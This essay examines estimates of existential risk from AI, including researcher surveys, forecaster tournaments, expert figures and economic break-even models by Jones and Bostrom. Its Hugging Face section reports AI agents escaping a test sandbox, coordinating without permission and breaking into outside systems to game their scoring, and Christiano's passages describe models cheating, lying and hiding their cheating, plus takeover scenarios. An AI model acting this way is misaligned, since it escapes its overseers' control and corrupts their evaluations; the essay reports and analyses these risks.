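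*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 edition. The median then doubled to 10% in little more than a year, while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

AI Impacts has also asked researchers to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives medians from an early edition: 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Medians for separate answers need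 not add up to 100%. The typical respondent leaned towards optimism but put a quarter of the probability on the two extremes.

The 2023 edition of the survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), has the best evidence on how individuals divided probability between good and bad outcomes. It surveyed 2,778 researchers. In the peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart), 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of everyone who answered (0.68 × 0.48), still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

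This is good evidence that many researchers see human-level AI as a high-variance bet, but weaker evidence that they expect an extreme outcome. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. They also disagreed about how fast AI should progress over the next five years, with 34% wanting faster progress, 34% slower progress, and 29% the current pace.

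### Who answers, and what the question says

When most people ignore a survey, those who answer may not be typical. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) makes this point about the 2023 edition, which had a 15% response rate. Researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the invitation. In the latest edition, about 760 people gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes. They were half of those who answered the question but only 4% of those invited. If everyone who didn't answer thought the danger was small, concern would be rare in the field.

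Nothing suggests that the bias is that large, and some of it may run the other way. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws names from. Self-selection can matter a lot, though. When researchers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the median answer before the event was about 50%.

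Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. In reply to complaints about the survey's methods, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that 95% of those who began the survey reached the last question, and that four different wordings of the extinction question produced similar answers. So few people quit partway through because of the subject, and the result doesn't depend on one wording. But all four wordings ask about extinction, so comparing them can't show the effect of researchers raising the subject.

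Answers to other questions in the same survey depend far more on wording. The latest respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions differ a little in meaning, but hardly enough to explain a 56-year gap.

Summaries can also misreport forecasts. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. A commenter noticed that the institute had actually asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario came closest to the truth. The institute then corrected its report.

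Agreement among AI systems adds little evidence about how likely the extremes are. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the models' median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models learned from human writing, which includes reports of surveys of researchers, so their answers may well repeat the surveys' figure rather than provide independent evidence for it.

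### Experts and superforecasters

Understanding AI and predicting its effects are different skills, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI experts with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, with prizes for good arguments, but their estimates ended almost as far apart as they began.

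The superforecasters' good record on elections and wars is a reason to trust them, but their record on AI is poor. They gave an AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Underestimating AI progress does not prove that a forecaster is wrong about extinction, but fast progress leaves less time to find and fix the dangers.

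The superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress than the experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for an AI that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. So a person can expect rapid progress without sharing the experts' fears. In spring 2026, the institute also asked its forecasters how likely AI was to kill at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes these surveys as the best attempt so far to estimate the danger. It concludes that AI will "probably not" kill us all, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

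### Estimates from late 2026

Some of the people closest to the technology are much more worried. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures of late 2026, he said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. He defines a takeover as AI systems with their own goals deciding what happens on Earth, with no human able to stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover.

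Christiano gives three main reasons for concern. First, AI is starting to automate AI research, which could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. Second, developers train these systems to get high scores, and the systems increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Third, when developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. The third reason matters most, because the first two would be less alarming if developers could reliably correct problems. Christiano hopes for better odds than a coin flip because he does not expect people to build AI in the fastest possible way, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high.

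According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he calls absurdly high.

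At the other end, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable takeover. He told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, that the biggest danger is a few organisations controlling AI and, through it, the information people receive. That is one of the bad outcomes in the previous section, so even someone sceptical of a takeover may expect more than small effects.

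Several of these estimates look comparable but are about different events.

| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | 10% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None | 0.38% (median) |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | None given | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | None given | About 50% |
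| Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None given | Fastest and easiest development | About 50% |
| Experts in an MIT study | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | No further safeguards | 10% |

The last row comes from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, which describes a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative based on input from more than 270 experts. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so this 10% is barely comparable to Hubinger's.

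The conditions behind an estimate matter just as much. Suppose someone thinks a takeover has a 50% chance if nobody restrains AI development and a 5% chance if governments do, and that governments are 80% likely to act. Their overall estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. Someone else with the same beliefs might quote only the 50%. A reader of Hanania's article says that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Their low estimates would then be a poor argument against restricting it.

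People drop these details when they repeat the numbers. For example, Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", although the survey question also covered a future in which people survive but lose control.

Most of the alarming estimates also come from a small group. Irving and Nanda gave theirs in interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a good reason to join a safety team, so safety staff aren't a random sample of informed opinion, though they may still be right and they see systems before the public does. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk before 2050, three mathematics professors said 60–80%. Others said the risk was low,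 and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a further group thought too little was known to give a number.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the OpenAI staff running the test. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could beat it.

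Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents pursued a goal nobody had intended, worked together without permission and took control of the computers running their evaluation. He says the two main missing steps were treating people as obstacles to overcome and trying to take control of everything. He fears more capable systems could take both.

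A sceptic can accept all these facts and draw a different conclusion. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, and its isolation failed, so the incident looks like a serious security failure with a fairly ordinary remedy. The agents were trying to get a better score, and cheating on a test is far from ruling the world. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, stresses the gap between software and the physical world. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions, where the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece ruins the result. He adds that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

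Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI would not need hands, because it could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Deceiving a scientist would get the AI access to a laboratory, which answers part of Xing's objection, but the experiment could still fail.

The dispute is over how much more likely such an incident is in a world heading for takeover than in one where AI stays under control. Suppose someone had put the chance of takeover at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the incident was twice as likely in the dangerous world, the odds become 2 to 9 and the estimate rises to 18%. If it was ten times as likely, the estimate rises to 53%. If a safe world with careless testing would have produced it just as often, the estimate stays at 10%.

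A ratio of one seems too low. The agents cooperated on a large scale towards something their developers did not want, and anyone who thought this would never happen should now be more worried. But a ratio of ten would mean such incidents hardly ever happen in worlds that turn out well. New technologies often have bad accidents before people learn to control them, and it is hard to see why AI would be different.

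### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact because they understand how asteroids move. People estimating the risk from AI have neither a record of similar cases nor an accepted theory, so their estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers.

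They also doubt that anyone can demonstrate skill at this kind of forecasting. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If the true chance of each was 1%, there was a 37% chance of seeing no disasters (0.99^100). If the true chance was 0.1%, there was a 90% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of whether the forecaster's estimates were right or ten times too high. For human extinction, there can't be even one past case to check.

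Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2023 that members of the public put the chance of AI causing extinction at several per cent when asked for a percentage, but at less than one in a million when asked for odds and shown examples of rare events. Experts' answers probably vary less with wording, but nobody knows how much less.

This objection became popular during the alarm of September 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific, which lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A flat prediction that AI will kill everyone within ten years passes her test, because human survival to 2036 would refute it, but a 10% chance fails because survival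 would be the expected outcome anyway.

The people who give the numbers accept much of this. Christiano says there is no quantitative model or set of comparable cases to consult, and that any figure is a subjective opinion. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

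They reply that refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgement, because a government that ignores a danger is acting as though the danger is small. Unreliable estimates can also be too low, so showing that 10% has no firm basis does not show that 1% is closer to the truth. Another reader of Hanania's article argues that precision hardly matters, because a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction both warrant cutting the risk by a large factor.

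That last argument supports only precautions that require little sacrifice. Someone deciding whether to give up ten years of medical progress needs to know whether the risk is nearer 0.38% or 50%, and these surveys can't settle that. But they do show that a large share of informed people don't rule out disaster, and that is a good reason to examine the arguments for it. One is Christiano's claim that models learn to hide their cheating, which researchers can test directly.

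### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, but over decades and with people still in control. On this view, very good and very bad outcomes are both unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own obstacles, and adoption is the slowest because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings around them. People are also more careful where mistakes could kill. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to notice problems and keep AI under control, so they recommend policies that favour resilience over restriction.

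Some expert opinion fits this picture better than it might seem to. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century", such as electricity, by 2040. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 48.5% expected a fairly or very good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. But the poll asked for one expected result, so someone who gave extinction a 20% chance could still have answered "fairly good".

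The main reply is that AI could become dangerous before most of the economy adopts it. An AI company can use its own models to design better ones without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers know more about the latest systems, but they also have a stronger motive to believe their work will transform the world.

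The Hugging Face incident partly supports this reply. The agents did their damage during a test inside the company, so slow adoption elsewhere did not protect anyone. But the agents needed outside computers with weak enough defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will adapt, as they have to earlier forms of hacking.

Their two arguments are also in some tension, because if nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an extreme outcome, nobody can be sure that it is small. The history of electricity is a good reason to expect gradual change from tools that people operate, but it is a weaker guide to systems that could do nearly all the work of operating and improving themselves, because no past technology could do that.

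### Large gains and large dangers together

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has modelled the choice between growth and existential risk, observes that large gains and large dangers are most likely in the same worlds. An AI would have to be very capable to cure most diseases or to defeat every attempt to stop it. If progress stalls, AI will probably do neither.

The table below uses a simple example to show how this affects the spread. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, and a 10% chance of disaster overall. In the first row, disaster is equally likely whether or not AI becomes powerful. In the second, disaster can happen only if AI becomes powerful. In the third, that is still true, but the chance of powerful AI is 80%.

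| Assumption | Disaster | Very large gain | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger unrelated to AI's power | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| Danger only from powerful AI | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| The same, with powerful AI twice as likely | 20% | 60% | 20% |

On its own, linking the danger to the gain slightly narrows the spread of outcomes, because more of the disasters now destroy what would have been very large gains. It also changes the effect of news about AI progress. In the third row, both extremes are twice as likely as in the second, and the chance of a middling outcome falls from 60% to 20%. A breakthrough therefore makes both extremes more likely, and people who expect AI to stall can reasonably consider both less likely.

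In this example, a 10% overall chance of disaster and a 40% chance that powerful AI arrives imply a 25% chance of disaster if it does arrive (10 ÷ 40). Russell's estimate of $13.5 quadrillion assumes that human-level AI has arrived, so it should be compared with the 25%. Comparing it with the 10% is an easy mistake to make, but it would adjust only the danger, and not the benefit, for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive. In the notation used earlier, 1 − q = d/p, where d is the overall chance of disaster, p is the chance that such AI arrives, and 1 − q is the chance that things go badly once it does.

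The link is imperfect in both directions. According to ARCHES, AI could conceivably lead to extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. If two of the ten percentage points of risk come from weaker systems, the risk from powerful AI is 8 ÷ 40, or 20%. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold may also bring large medical benefits without being capable of a takeover. The more of the gain such tools can provide, the weaker Jones's observation becomes.

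Pessimists can accept the link and still reject the idea that AI might be either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. One reader of Hanania's article thinks that people will probably either die or see little change, because an AI that could cure all diseases would also be much better at killing us. If disaster follows in nine out of ten cases where AI becomes powerful, the chances in the example are 36% for disaster, 60% for a middling result and 4% for the very large gain.

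## How much risk would the benefits justify?

Whether to build human-level AI depends on how much risk the benefits justify, as well as on the chance of disaster. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, both calculate a break-even risk, above which people would be better off without the technology. Some of Jones's figures are as low as 2%, while Bostrom's simplest model gives 97%. The two models are closely related, though, and most of the gap comes from their assumptions about longer life.

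### What a year of life is worth

To weigh income against survival, Jones has to measure both in the same unit. He uses utility and gives death a utility of zero. He then needs to know how much a year of life is worth compared with what people buy in that year.

Economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they have paid $10 million to prevent one expected death. That is roughly the American figure for a 40-year-old, who might live another 40 years, so each year of life is worth about $250,000. This is about six times the $40,000 or so that the average American consumes in a year.

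Extra consumption also loses value as people get richer. Economists call this risk aversion, because someone who gains little from extra money won't gamble much to get it, and they measure it with a number called gamma. Let c be a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average. With a gamma of 2, the utility of a year is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

The constant 7 is chosen so that a year at today's consumption is worth 6, to match the evidence. Doubling someone's consumption raises the utility of a year to 6.5, and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9. Utility can't exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would make a year of life at most a sixth better. With a gamma of 1, utility is 6 + ln c, which rises slowly but has no ceiling. A tenfold increase in consumption then raises utility to 8.3, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 10.6.

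Russell's estimate of $13.5 quadrillion assumes every dollar is equally valuable, which means a gamma of zero. With a gamma of 2, a tenfold rise in an average American's income makes each year of life only 15% better.

### The cutoff

Jones supposes that society must either adopt a powerful AI or do without it for good. If society adopts it, there is a one-time chance, δ, that everyone dies at once. Let W₀ be total welfare without AI, and W₁ total welfare with AI if people survive. Adopting it is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × W₁ is greater than W₀, or

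δ < 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁.

He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. He counts people born later too, so he discounts the future at 1% a year, net of births. Together, discounting and deaths make each year count about 2% less than the one before.

With a gamma of 2, welfare without AI is 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.04, or 325. The second divisor is 4% because 1/c also shrinks by 2% a year as people get richer. If AI raises growth to 10%, 1/c shrinks by 10% a year, so the second divisor becomes 12% and welfare is 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 342. The cutoff is 1 − 325 ÷ 342, or 4.9% using the unrounded welfare figure.

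Jones repeats the calculation for other values of gamma, for an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and for an AI that also halves the death rate.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

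With a gamma of 1 or less, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists use values above 1. With a gamma of 2 or 3, the difference between fast growth and infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk is justified. Someone who accepts a gamma in this range can believe the highest forecasts of economic growth and still refuse a 10% risk of extinction.

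### Why longer life changes the answer

Halving mortality raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29% when gamma is 2. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the same equation would give a cutoff of about 26%, so nearly all the increase comes from longevity. Longer life has a larger effect than wealth because it adds years worth almost the ceiling of 7, while wealth can only improve years that are already close to that ceiling. Jones says that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both are about whether people are alive.

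This result depends on Jones's assumption that extra money soon matters little to people, while each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before, apart from the discount for time. That seems roughly right for the choice between dying at 70 and dying at 90, but nobody knows whether people would value their second century as much.

The evidence behind the factor of six also comes from very small risks. Somebody who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would not necessarily accept $1 million for a 1-in-10 chance. The cutoff is fairly sensitive to this factor. If a year of life were worth twelve times yearly consumption instead of six, the cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 2.6%. If it were worth three times, the cutoff would rise to 8.7%.

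A journal, American Economic Review: Insights, published the paper a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

### Running AI for a while

Jones also has a simpler model, in which society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year brings 10% growth and a fixed chance of extinction. The best time to stop is when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If the risk is 1% a year, society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

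With a gamma of 1, society would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a gamma of 2, it would stop after four and a half years, become 57% richer and accept a 4% chance. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the ratio would be 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society should never start. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures. Nobody can currently tell these two risks apart, yet with a gamma of 1 the difference determines whether society runs the AI for 40 years or not at all.

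In a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden pointed out that this model has no growth once the AI is off. He added ordinary growth of 2% a year, which makes AI worth less risk because people would get richer anyway. He also let the danger build up over time instead of arriving all at once. With a gamma close to 1, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

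He also considered a six-month pause for safety work, assuming growth of 30% and a yearly risk of 1%. If the pause cut the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, welfare fell slightly in most cases because the growth came later. Welfare rose, by up to 3.27%, where gamma was low and either people discounted the future little or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in another calculation, of the best pause length. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

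In his treatment of population, if AI makes the population grow by 1% a year, that exactly cancels a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and society should keep running the AI for ever. Houlden notes that the same reasoning favours taking any number of 50–50 gambles between extinction and slightly more than doubling total welfare. Humanity would have less than a 0.1% chance of surviving ten of them. This is a good reason not to rely on expected value alone when extinction is a possible outcome.

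### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's first model leaves out wealth and compares only life expectancies. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left. He also assumes that with superintelligence, rejuvenation would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

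If launching superintelligence now has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the figure would be 98.6%. Bostrom also tries a far smaller gain, in which superintelligence extends the remaining 40 years to 60. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

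Jones's formula explains the distance between the two models. Once people are so rich that extra wealth no longer matters, his cutoff becomes

1 − (r + m₁) ÷ (r + m₀),

where r is the discount rate and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without and with AI. On his assumptions this is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 2, or 25%, which is why his last two columns settle just above that figure. Bostrom's model is the same formula with no discounting and a much larger fall in mortality.

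| Years left without AI | Years left with AI | Discount rate | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1% | 25% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 0% | 97% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 3% | 44% |
| 40 | 60 | 0% | 33% |
| 40 | 60 | 3% | 15% |

Bostrom uses 3% as the middle discount rate in his later models, and that rate more than halves the 97%. It makes a year of life a century from now count about a twentieth as much as a year of life now. That is hard to defend as a principle, but many people care much more about the next decade than about a distant one.

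### Is it surgery or Russian roulette?

Critics of AI companies often compare them to people playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. In Russian roulette, a healthy person risks death and gains nothing by surviving. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong because it treats the present as safe, when about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and everyone now alive will eventually die too. MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

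He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass, the patient expects to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation could kill him immediately, but if it works he gains many years in better health. Whether and when he should have it depends on how much he values later years, how much better he would feel, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon become available.

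The analogy is useful because it makes people compare two dangers, but it also makes the matter seem more urgent than it is for most people. A patient with six months to live who could gain ten years should accept a risk of dying of up to 95%. But the average person in Bostrom's model has 40 years left, like a healthy 33-year-old considering an operation to prevent his death at 73. He could wait years for a better surgeon. Real surgeons also have a record of earlier operations, but nobody has performed this one before, and the first attempt would put all of humanity at risk.

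People have always died, but humanity has continued through their children. Surgery is a fair comparison for someone who considers only the lives of people now alive. For the species, roulette is a closer comparison, unless some other disaster is likely to end it. Bostrom believes that the danger from other new technologies will probably grow, but he doesn't put a figure on it in his first model.

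### The people who do not exist yet

Bostrom openly adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist, extinction destroys far more than the remaining years of the living. He left analysis of the impersonal view for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction very uncharacteristic, because Bostrom's earlier writing about the quadrillions of people who might live in the future helped found longtermism. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

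It is easy to add future people to his model. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, will have F further years of life for each person now alive, with or without AI. The break-even risk becomes

1,360 ÷ (1,400 + F).

If ten more people will each live 80 years for every person alive today, F is 800 and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 62%. With a thousand more, it falls to 1.7%. At present birth rates, that many births would take about 60,000 years, which is short compared with the time our species has existed.

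But future people might also gain from AI. If AI made their lives 35 times longer too, the break-even risk would return to 97%. Jones finds a similar reversal. With infinite consumption and a gamma of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers his cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for mortality. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Longer lives with an unchanged birth rate make the population grow faster forever, which is an enormous gain when the future is hardly discounted.

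That 91% assumes people can never live longer without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality in 50 years anyway, Jones's equation gives a cutoff of about 22%. Counting future generations therefore favours caution mainly if they can get most of the benefits without AI, or from a safer AI built later. A society that would otherwise stay poor and short-lived for ever has much more reason to take the risk.

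### What living people want

Even someone who counts only living people has to ask what those people care about. The first commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Häggström, who cares about future generations, similarly complains that Bostrom's discussion of caring for others covers only people alive today.

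Bostrom argues that such concerns roughly cancel out, since a grandparent may want a slower launch for a grandchild's sake while the grandchild wants a faster one for the grandparent's. This argument works for living relatives but not for the wish that humanity should continue, because nobody has an opposite wish of similar strength. In the forum discussion, he accepted that people have this preference and said it belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk. He also said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct overall, only as one part of a more plausible view.

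Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's figures. If you asked them what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, he expects they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%. They would more likely dismiss the question as absurd. This is his guess, not a survey result. People often reject strange offers before thinking about them, but they may also have good reasons to reject this one, such as doubting that anyone could keep the promise.

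Bostrom cites one piece of empirical evidence, a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He uses it to show that old people value staying alive. It also implies that those patients valued a year in excellent health at most about 9% more than a year in their present state. For life to become twice or ten times as good, as in some of his models, much more than health would therefore have to improve.

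### Everyone at once

Each person faces the same risk of death whether 10% of the population is certain to die or there is a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones and Bostrom both treat the two cases as equivalent. Jones notes that many people would not, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

In a population of eight billion, the certain death of 10% of people and a 10% chance of extinction both have an expected toll of 800 million deaths. The certain deaths would be the worst disaster in history, but 7.2 billion people would remain to raise children and carry on their languages and work. With the extinction risk, there is a one in ten chance that everyone dies. Anyone who values the survival of humanity even slightly should think this risk is worse, as long as the certain deaths do not themselves lead to collapse.

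One reader attacked the 97% figure using a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The same calculation would then justify a launch certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, and the reader argued that if a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, it must be monstrous too.

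Bostrom replied that the break-even figure concerns only life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to letting technology advance, and that the outcome would be extremely unequal. The first point is fair, since his later models include more of what matters and give lower figures. His distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is less convincing, because a company that launched a system it thought 97% likely to kill everyone would be doing much more than letting technology advance.

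Both models also assign the worst outcome a value of zero, which leaves out anything worse than death. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thinks that inescapable servitude is a more typical result of AI that is almost aligned, or aligned only with the powerful. Someone answered that there is no economic reason to enslave people once machines do everything better, and the commenter replied that powerful people also like to dominate others. If the bad outcome were valued at minus 1,400 years of good life instead of zero, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%. Even a small chance of such an outcome matters a great deal, but nobody has a sound way to estimate that chance.

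### Who agrees to the operation?

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. He would instead ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom answered a similar objection in the forum discussion. He said that although the patient makes the final decision, it still helps to work out what each choice would mean for the patient. He also expects the decision about AI to come from processes that are far from ideal, so the practical question is how people can influence them. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but not of the analogy, which seems reasonable largely because we imagine a patient who has given informed consent.

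A majority vote would not fully solve the problem. In ordinary medicine, a dying patient can accept an experimental treatment and his neighbour can refuse it. With superintelligence, neither can choose only for himself. A majority in favour would expose everyone else to a risk of death, while a majority against would deny the dying their best hope. Imposing the risk seems worse to most people, because we usually distinguish between endangering someone and failing to cure them, though someone with a fatal illness might reasonably disagree.

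### Who gains, and who bears the risk?

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The difference matters most when the gain is modest. If AI adds 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 8 years left breaks even at a risk of 71%, while a child with 65 years left breaks even at 24%. If it gives everyone 1,400 years, the figures are 99% and 95%. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour a faster launch.

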